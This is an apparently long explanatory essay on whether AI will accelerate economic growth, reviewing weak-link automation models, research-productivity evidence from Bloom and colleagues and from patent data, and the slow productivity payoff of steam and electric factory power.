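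This result depends on one very uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work machines did in each decade. They had it list a hundred or more tasks that each industry needed both in 1950 and today, then estimate how far firms had automated each task at various dates. They also had it document its sources. They then took a simple average. They call the measurement "heroic", and they plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

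If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over workers in private business would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Because these are lower limits, the lead could still be large, but the data would no longer show it. Machines have surely improved faster than people, but it is much less clear that this difference explains nearly all productivity growth since 1950.

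Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 57% of TFP growth if the elasticity σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. A σ of 0.5 also implies that people's own improvement and all other sources of growth together contributed −0.9% a year, which is hard to believe. Either σ is well below 0.5 or ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation are too high.

The estimates have also changed as the paper developed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the two economists' February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gives machines a lead of at least 5 points a year over a slightly different baseline, while the March version gives at least 3 points across all the industries studied.

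Even if the 87% is right, it does not settle the dispute between the two views. Automating a new task requires someone to invent the machine and a firm willing to buy it. In the model, firms switch as soon as the machine is cheaper, without resistance from managers, trade unions or regulators. The model's bottlenecks therefore come entirely from the work itself, and real institutions could only add to the delay.

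### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to look ahead, with machines taking over more tasks as they improve. The feedback is essentially Davidson and colleagues' economic loop, and ideas become harder to find about as quickly as in their figure for general research. The main difference is the low elasticity, which means that the shrinking set of tasks that still need people slows the feedback.

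The newest figures for the two simulations come from a talk that Charles Jones gave in May 2026 under the same title as his essay. The first simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% to 3% over more than half a century, and income per person in 2060 is about 15% above its old trend. The second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth then starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income is about three times its trend level. In the March version of this simulation, growth in 2040 was just under 10%.

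A rough formula shows why the two futures are so different. For each simulation, the strength of the feedback is

Φ ≈ (workers' own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Workers' own improvement is 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti admit they chose by introspection, and total output grows by 3%. With an automation rate of 1.7%, Φ is about 1, or 0.95 by a more exact calculation. With 4%, it is about 2. As in Davidson and colleagues' condition, growth explodes if the figure is above 1. Below 1, growth settles at

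long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

which for a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% comes to 19% a year. So even the "business as usual" simulation ends in growth far beyond anything a country has sustained, although it takes well over a century to get there. Because Φ is so close to 1, small changes to the assumptions matter a great deal. By the same rough formula, an elasticity of 0.2 gives long-run growth of about 7%, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives an explosion.

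The long-run outcome also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow simulation. But the growth paths in that simulation look the same for about 75 years under either assumption, so nobody could tell from the growth figures during that time which one was true. In the fast simulation of the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

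Despite the small numbers, Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns in his essay that the same weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link, while the economy gets most of the benefit only after automating nearly all of them.

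### How much better machines speed up research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea of weak links to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who co-wrote the 2019 paper, sets out to measure what Amodei calls the marginal return to intelligence. The laboratory spends its budget on people and on machines, including AI, microscopes and particle accelerators, and moves money to wherever it buys the most progress. Jones describes bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which is related to the elasticity by σ = 1/(1 − θ), so when θ is −1, σ is 0.5.

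In the United States, roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of this counts as machines, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1%, and the effect shrinks as they get better. If they become infinitely good at what they already do and θ is −1, progress becomes

(1/(1 − 1/3))² = 2.25 times as fast.

The factor of 1.5 is squared because it applies twice. Removing the machine tasks as a weak link raises progress by a factor of 1.5, as the formula for total output would predict. The laboratory also no longer has to spend a third of its budget on those tasks, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people to do the rest.

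But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and equipment that no AI can replace. A laboratory with a perfect AI would still need electricity and have to wait for telescope time. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence makes progress 1.44 times as fast.

Giving AI the tasks that people do now has far larger effects. If people keep a share h of their current research tasks and machines are infinitely good at all the others, progress speeds up by a factor of

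(1/(h × 2/3))²

| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones takes a tenfold acceleration as his standard for transformative AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth about 10- to 20-fold. With θ at −1, AI must take over slightly more than half of human tasks to reach that standard, however clever it is. But if it takes over 80%, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. For Amodei's country of geniuses, this means the range of research tasks AI can do from a data centre matters more than how well it does them.

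These figures describe the immediate effect for a given budget, and part of it fades in fields where ideas get harder to find.

The most direct evidence for θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who compared research teams with different members. They found values of θ below zero across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about −1. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a strong scientist and a weak one may combine on a paper differently from how an AI combines with a microscope.

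Benjamin Jones adds examples of research tasks that machines have already made almost infinitely easier. Inverting a matrix from a large dataset would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and spectrometers far exceed human senses, and AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI that predicts protein structures, has done little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole. These examples show convincingly that a huge improvement in one task does not produce a comparable improvement in the whole field. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do many kinds of task at once, because no earlier research machine could.

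The effect should vary greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, thinking is nearly all of the work, so the share of tasks left to people could become very small. In particle physics or drug development, experiments such as clinical trials make up much more of the work. An average for all of science would probably understate the effect in mathematics and overstate it in medicine.

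A second bottleneck lies outside the laboratory. Suppose productivity growth became ten times as fast in half the economy and didn't change in the other half. Overall productivity growth would at first be 5.5 times as fast, but the Baumol effect would then pull it back towards the rate of the slow half. Benjamin Jones still thinks much smaller accelerations are worth having. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people today.

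### Intelligence and physical work

In both models, what matters is which tasks machines can do and how well they do them. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, ask whether doing a task means acting on the physical world. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, divide production into a physical sector P and an intelligence sector I:

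Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical sector, and the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 1/(1 − ρ). Intelligence tasks are those that someone could do from anywhere. Surgery and classroom teaching take much thought, but they count as physical because the surgeon or teacher has to be there. The sectors depend on each other. In a school, for example, AI could write excellent teaching materials, but somebody must still run the classroom, and beyond some point better materials hardly help.

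If P stays fixed while I grows without limit, output rises to a ceiling, which the formula for infinite automation gives. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They use the elasticity between capital and labour that the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for manufacturing, with published values from 0.5 to 0.7. Output can still grow a lot before it saturates. If intelligence accounted for half of all costs, the ceiling would be 2 times today's output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 5 times at 0.7.

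They separate the sectors because the inputs grow at different speeds. By their figures, the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, and the decline is slowing. The American labour force grows by less than 1% a year. Firms therefore automate intelligence tasks first, and people move into physical work. In their baseline simulation, wages rise at first, because the economy becomes more productive, and then fall as more workers crowd into the physical sector. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence tasks and level off some time after it is complete.

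Some of the evidence for saturation concerns individual people. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed a group of children with IQs above 140, and many had good but unremarkable careers. He had tested two future Nobel Prize winners and rejected them because their scores were too low. This shows that a high IQ isn't enough for great achievement. But it is weak evidence about AI, since the differences between schoolchildren are tiny compared with the difference between one scientist and a million fast copies.

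The more serious difficulty is that the physical sector doesn't have to stay fixed. Engineers with better AI can design machine tools, batteries and robots, which increase P. Intelligence can also replace some physical work, as a video call replaces a business trip. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. If the two sectors became good substitutes, more AI could raise output in their model indefinitely with the same physical inputs.

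### Whether the bottlenecks will last

In these models, the same assumptions about what AI will be able to do can produce forecasts that differ by tens of percentage points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI rather than about how soon it will arrive. Most of that disagreement would disappear if everyone accepted an elasticity of 0.3 and a slow rate of automation, but critics of the weak-link models have given several reasons not to accept these assumptions.

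Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model can't be aimed at particular tasks. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage, whether the task is sorting data or lifting a patient. In practice, the most valuable inventions are those that remove the bottleneck. The weak-link formula supports this, because when σ is low the slow tasks quickly take up most of total costs, and anyone who speeds them up can make a large profit.

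However, inventors have always had this incentive, and decades of rising relative prices have not made education or nursing improve at anything like the pace of computing. Jones and Tonetti's data also reflect whatever firms did between 1950 and 2023 to relieve their own bottlenecks. Directed innovation therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes it work much better than before. That is plausible for tasks that were slow to improve because nobody could write down the rules, such as answering customers' letters, but less so for tasks in which customers are paying for a person's time.

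Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. The amount of each task that gets done would then be

machine productivity × machines + human productivity × people + digital productivity × digital workers

A company could increase its digital workforce by investing, so slow population growth would no longer hold it back. But this doesn't change σ. If digital workers could do only cognitive tasks, the ceiling in the first table would still apply, though people moving into other jobs would raise it somewhat. If they could also control robots and do nearly everything, few weak links would remain, and σ would matter little. The objection is therefore about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon.

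The blogger Peter McCluskey makes that argument explicitly in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, and says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, since machines that do every task can also build more machines. He expects energy to be among the limits that remain after 2030. The elasticity would then apply to energy instead, but building a power station takes a few years, compared with about twenty to raise a worker.

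McCluskey and Jones therefore disagree mostly about timing. If the share of tasks left to people falls by 1.7% a year, it halves every 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it halves about every 17 years. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030, which would remove most of the remaining tasks within a few years. Davidson and colleagues found in their own model that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

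McCluskey's evidence is much better for mental work than for physical work. He cites the research group METR's measurements, which show a rapid increase in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and claims that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. He also argues that software is no longer the main obstacle to useful robots and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. Driverless cars are a reason for caution, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

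A third possibility is that people and machines do the bottleneck tasks together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, so a better computer never makes somebody better at a task that is still human. Coey thinks the model may therefore understate growth, because people often use AI as a partner. Radiology is an example of how this partnership can work across a whole occupation. Charles Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and that they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of the job, and speeding up that part made the rest more valuable. This fits the weak-link account of wages, but it also means AI increased the output of an occupation that still needed people.

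Coey also doubts the equation for new ideas. Jones and Tonetti take the effects of extra research and of existing knowledge from past data, but AI might help scientists find and combine earlier results, or choose better experiments. Either would make research more productive than the past data imply. Coey only suggests this effect and does not estimate its size.

Firms can also reorganise work so that old bottlenecks matter less. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model jobs as sequences of steps that a firm can divide between people and AI. They find that AI tends to do several consecutive steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. An insurer that rearranges claims handling to group the AI's steps together may avoid a handover after each one. In their model, a small improvement in AI can then have a disproportionately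 large effect, because it makes a whole chain of steps worth automating.

The elasticity may even depend on the size of the firm. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Scale* that adapting an AI to a particular task has a fixed cost, such as training. A company that inspects a million parts a year can spread this cost over all of them, while a workshop that inspects a thousand may do better to keep its inspector. The ease of replacing labour with AI is therefore a result of the model rather than an assumption, and it should change as training becomes cheaper.

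Reorganisation takes time, so the elasticity is probably lower over two years than over twenty. A company that buys a much better AI system this year still has the same offices, contracts and job descriptions, so it may gain little. After a decade of redesigning its work around the system, it may need far less of whatever was scarce before. If unlimited cognitive work arrived tomorrow and σ were 0.3, output would at first rise by about 19%. If σ then rose to 0.75 as firms reorganised, the eventual gain would be about 240%.

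## Research effort and growth in long-run statistics

Both kinds of growth model imply that more people looking for ideas should mean faster progress, which we can check against long-run statistics. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of world population going back a million years. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the rate. He also assumed that for most of history better technology produced more people rather than richer people, because population grew until food became scarce again. Together these assumptions imply that population should grow at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so the rate should rise as population grows.

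| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, which is close to proportional given how rough the early estimates are. The pattern ended soon afterwards, as richer families had fewer children.

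Population and its growth rate might have risen together for some other reason, such as the spread of writing or trade. Kremer therefore compared regions that lost contact when rising seas flooded the land bridges at the end of the ice age. In 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and mainland Australia 0.03, and their technology ranked in the same order. Tasmania, with a few thousand people, lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. The four regions' technology ranking matches their order by land area, which would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening if size made no difference. This is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

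Kremer's results are fairly good evidence that more minds produced more technology over thousands of years. They are much less evidence about what limits growth today, because they concern population, not income. Also, a new way of growing wheat raises population only after farmers use it, and the centuries between data points left plenty of time for new methods to spread slowly. Kremer doesn't expect populous countries to be richer. He points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire and was rich because its skills and institutions let it use technology from elsewhere. He also allows that something other than invention may have become the main constraint on growth since the Second World War.

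### The argument from Asian talent

In a 2023 column that Marginal Revolution quotes, Cowen observes that the development of Korea, China, India and other regions has brought a huge number of potential innovators into the world economy. Yet American growth was higher on average in the 1960s than in recent times. Cowen credits the point to the economist Garett Jones and concludes that extra talent is valuable but that "getting stuff done is just very difficult".

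The problem with this argument is that nobody knows how fast America would have grown without the extra talent. Suppose, for illustration, that Asian researchers doubled the world's research effort over 40 years, adding about 1.7 percentage points to its annual growth rate. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, as in the earlier calculations, technology would eventually grow almost 0.6 points a year faster. If growth would otherwise have slowed by the same amount, the growth rate would have stayed the same, and the talent would have appeared to have no effect.

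Cowen's observation counts heavily against Romer's 1990 model, in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. It is less useful for forecasting the effects of AI. Asia's engineers and scientists took a generation to train, and many of them spent those decades adapting methods that rich countries already used. Companies could add AIs as researchers much faster and put them all to work on new problems.

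### Dividing growth by research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each unit of research produces. They rearranged the idea production function into a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / research effort

To measure effort, they divided research spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled workers that the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory equipment counts as the number of workers it would have paid for. If Romer's model were right, the ratio would stay constant. It fell in almost every case that Bloom and colleagues examined, as these figures from their 2017 working paper show:

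| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American TFP | 1930s to 2000s | rose 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rose 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | rose 6-fold | fell 12-fold |
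| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | rose 9-fold | fell 5-fold |

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This pace held for more than four decades, but only because chip companies and their suppliers increased their research effort 18-fold. Estimates of the increase range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of these companies' research one counts, because many of them also make other products.

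For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the rise in effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. The economy-wide figure matters because inventors can move on when one technology runs out of improvements, as they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. If new fields had made up for the declines in older ones, economy-wide research productivity should not have fallen.

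In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that the results depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, chip research would have become about 64,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added each year was more than a million times as large by the end of that period.

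Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about exponential growth, the kind that has raised living standards for more than a century. This is a good answer if the question is what limits growth, since a fixed gain matters less as an economy gets richer. It also means that their ratio measures growth per researcher, not the number of ideas in the ordinary sense.

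### Ideas that nobody uses

Growth per researcher depends on two steps:

growth / research effort = (new ideas / research effort) × (growth / new ideas)

Researchers turn effort into ideas, and firms and farms turn ideas into growth. Bloom and colleagues measure only the combined result, so a failure at either step looks the same. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses seeds as an example. The crop figures in the table are average yields on American farms. If plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, perhaps because they hadn't heard of them or feared a bad harvest, yields would stagnate while research spending rose. The calculation would then make it look as if the breeders had run short of ideas.

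TFP has the same weakness. Guzey and colleagues point to Italy, where TFP has been flat since 1970 although real GDP per person has doubled. If TFP measured innovation, Italy would have made no technological progress in half a century. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that TFP also changes when workers and capital move between firms. They mention other possible reasons for the decline in research productivity, including "defensive" research by large companies to protect their market position, and reduced spending on basic science.

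Moore's law largely avoids this problem, because transistor counts measure what engineers built, whether or not customers used it well. The 18-fold rise in effort is therefore the strongest evidence in the paper that progress itself became harder. But it comes from a single technology, and other fields may have become easier. The economy-wide figure includes those fields, but it also reflects every failure to adopt what they produced. The paper makes a convincing case that percentage growth has required more and more research, but it doesn't establish how much of the difficulty lies in finding ideas.

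### Four decades of patents

Separating the two steps requires a count of ideas that doesn't depend on growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts American patents and matches them to Census Bureau records covering almost all private firms outside farming from 1977 to 2021. In these data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

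Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending nevertheless rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for their evidence on firms. But these companies account for a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share has dropped from more than 70% to 30% as firms in software, professional services and wholesale trade have gained share. Researchers who study only the kinds of firms that used to dominate patenting could easily mistake those firms' decline for a decline in innovation overall.

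Fort and colleagues also measured how a firm's patenting changed when its research spending changed. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% produced about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–16, the same increase produced about 4.6% more. Returns within a firm still diminish, since patents rise by a much smaller percentage than spending, but they diminish less than they used to.

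If firms had started to patent more trivial inventions, the numbers would rise without any gain in useful ideas. The study therefore also counts breakthrough patents. Their text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. Only the top 5% of patents since 1836 qualify. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell sharply, but were still above their starting level when the series ended in 2011.

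Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms' average number of patents fell over time after adjusting for changes in research effort. They ran 18 versions of this test with different measures of research and patents, and found no general decline. The average was flat, rising or mixed in 15 versions and clearly declined in 2. One of those two gives Bloom and colleagues some support because it uses research spending and a plain count of patents, the most obvious measures.

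The study then examines whether firms have become worse at turning ideas into growth. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. The link varied from period to period, but it didn't weaken.

The decline was in the growth that all patenting firms shared, regardless of how much each had invented. This shared growth rose until the early 1990s and then fell to about its level in 1977–82, a period that included a severe recession. Part of the peak is an artefact, because Census data on finance and real estate begin only in 1992. Still, between 2007 and 2017 firms' own patents continued to predict higher sales, while factors other than patents and employment together reduced sales. The financial crisis of 2008 surely explains some of this.

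### What patents fail to measure

Patent counts leave out the many inventions that companies keep secret, and they give a new battery the same weight as a new bottle cap. Scientific discoveries and better ways to organise work are often never patented either. If these unpatented ideas matter most for growth, they could have become scarcer without any change in the patent data. Research, patents and sales may also be linked partly because firms that expect to expand have reason to spend more on research and to patent more.

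Patent counts also don't show how fast the stock of ideas is growing. If inventors add 1,000 patents a year to a stock of 10,000, the stock grows by 10%, but when it reaches 20,000, the same 1,000 patents add only 5%. Each researcher could therefore be as inventive as ever while percentage growth became harder to sustain, which is all that Bloom and colleagues claimed in their reply. Fort and colleagues recognise this difference and answer that the total stock of patents has grown faster over the period, with large swings. The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, but this answer is a real point of disagreement, which Bloom and colleagues could not have addressed in their 2021 reply because it came too early.

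The decline in common growth is also hard to interpret, because common growth includes what each firm gains from other firms' ideas. Since ideas are nonrival, those gains may be most of an idea's value. If the gains shrank because good methods now spread more slowly, the implementation view is right. But they may have shrunk because recent inventions are useful to fewer other firms, as a better way to target advertisements is less widely useful than the electric motor. In that case, good ideas are scarce even though patents are at record levels.

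### Possible causes of the common decline

Fort and colleagues do not identify a cause, but other economists have studied several possible ones. According to Asterisk, Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared the effects of corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and how fast lagging firms catch up with industry leaders. They found that slower catching up explains almost all of the decline in business dynamism, the rate at which new and better firms displace old ones. Akcigit and Ates describe this as slower diffusion of knowledge. Asterisk objects that their model includes the rate of catching up but not the reasons it changes, and that the rate could also fall because leaders own key patents or buy promising rivals.

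Ryan Decker and colleagues looked at how business moves between firms. Suppose one firm produces $100 of goods per hour of work, another produces $200, and each accounts for half of all hours. Average productivity is $150. If the more productive firm's share of hours rises to 60%, the average rises to $160 without any new ideas. If its share falls to 40%, the average drops to $140. Asterisk reports that the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. This would reduce total productivity growth even if inventors and laboratories did as well as before.

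These two explanations are harder to reconcile than Asterisk suggests. If the leaders are the most productive firms and are pulling further ahead, their growing share of the market should raise average productivity. Each finding could hold in different industries or at different times, but the two can't simply be added together.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also discusses demography. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin found that slower growth in the number of workers since the 1970s was an important cause of the long decline in the rate at which people start new firms. This cause is separate from a lack of ideas or bad policy. Fewer start-ups mean less pressure on established firms and fewer chances to show that a new method works.

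The evidence for regulation, a popular explanation for the decline in dynamism, is mixed. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline. State and local rules, such as licensing and zoning, could also contribute, as could established firms' influence on how officials apply the law. Akcigit and two other colleagues found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. So politics may protect leaders from competition even where the total amount of regulation hardly matters.

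Some of the decline may be an artifact of how Fort and colleagues measure sales. They count only sales by firms' establishments in the United States, but many American companies now design products at home, manufacture them abroad and report part of their profits there. The value of their ideas would then be missing from the American figures.

### What more researchers would achieve

Bloom and colleagues' results strengthen the case for adding AI researchers, though they are often taken as bad news about research. If growth requires research effort to double every 13 years, people cannot supply that effort indefinitely. The Economic Innovation Group notes that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, which cannot happen many more times. AI could keep research effort growing after the supply of additional people runs out.

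The same results imply that, with β at 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort, including equipment, would speed up growth only temporarily. Technology would eventually be about 2.1 times as productive as it would have been without the increase.

Fort and colleagues' results suggest that firms would still benefit from more ideas. They estimate that growth in patents accounts for about 19 percentage points of patenting firms' sales growth over 40 years, or roughly half a point a year. If AI doubled the growth of every firm's patent stock and the relationship held, these firms' sales would grow about half a point a year faster. That happens to be about what Cowen expects AI to add to growth in the whole economy. The patent calculation leaves out any benefit to other firms and assumes that patents cause the growth that accompanies them.

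The Economic Innovation Group concludes that millions of AI geniuses might not produce a productivity boom if other forces are holding firms back. How much AI could weaken those forces depends on what they are. If lagging firms don't know what the leaders know, cheap expert advice from AI might help them catch up, and AI could do more for growth by advising firms than by inventing things. If the problem is a shortage of workers and founders, AI might fill some of those roles. But if leaders use patents, acquisitions and political connections to keep rivals out, better advice won't get those rivals into the market, and the leaders can use AI too.

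## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Britain led the way in steam power, and the United States in electric factories and computers, but each technology took decades to have much effect on output per worker. Lack of access can hardly explain these delays, since they occurred in the countries that pioneered the technologies. Economists call all three general purpose technologies, because many industries can use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they lead to further inventions. Their histories help to show whether the delays came from a lack of knowledge or from something else.

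### Steam

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to British productivity growth in each period after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts adds the effect of more steam power per worker to the effect of producing that power more cheaply. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and income from steam engines was 1.2% of national income. The extra engines therefore raised output per worker by about 0.06% a year (1.2% of 5.2%). Cheaper power added about the same amount, and railways added 0.26% a year.

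| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed so little to productivity for so long mainly because early engines were expensive to run. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took an older engine 30 pounds. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the 19th century and 2 pounds by the early 20th. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Until costs fell, a mill owner with a good river had little reason to switch, and water still supplied as much power as steam in 1830.

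Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, were already using high-pressure steam engines in tin mines early in the nineteenth century. But these engines didn't pay in textile mills until the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, and scientists could not fully explain their advantage until about 1850. The steam engine of 1800 was an unfinished invention, so most of the delay came from a shortage of knowledge. Better engineers could probably have brought the gains forward by decades.

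### Electric motors in old factories

Electricity is the best-known case of delay because the economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain the disappointing results of computers. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

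Devine (1983) explains why in *From Shafts to Wires*, using reports by engineers of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

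Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else as it was. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. During the 1890s some factories began to use a separate motor and a shorter shaft for each group of machines, so that one department could shut down while another kept working. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. A few manufacturers also gave each machine its own motor, but this arrangement, called unit drive, did not become the most common until the 1920s.

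Unit drive was valuable mainly because it removed the shafts. Saving energy could not transform manufacturing, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and skylights, and extend a building without stopping production. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, since the roof no longer had to carry heavy machinery. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

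These are the figures for American manufacturing as a whole, with productivity set at 100 in 1899:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but productivity growth had not yet increased. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions. The paper also gives a total gain of 76% for the decade, but this seems slightly too high, since output per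 hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by only 52%.

### Why factory owners waited

If engineers knew about the benefits by 1901, the wait until the 1920s needs another explanation. David and Wright emphasise that replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. An owner who has already paid for a factory compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Suppose labour, materials and power cost $80 per unit of output in the old factory and $65 in a new one, but the building and machines for the new one add $20 per unit. The new factory's full cost is then $85, so the owner does better to keep the old one, even though anyone starting from scratch would choose the new design.

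A new factory design spreads slowly if owners adopt it only when their old factories wear out. If factories last 40 years and owners replace an equal number each year, only a quarter are new after ten years. A design that raises each factory's output by 30% would by then have raised total output by 7.5%.

Machine tools had to be redesigned too. In 1901 most had pulleys for a belt and no place to attach a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

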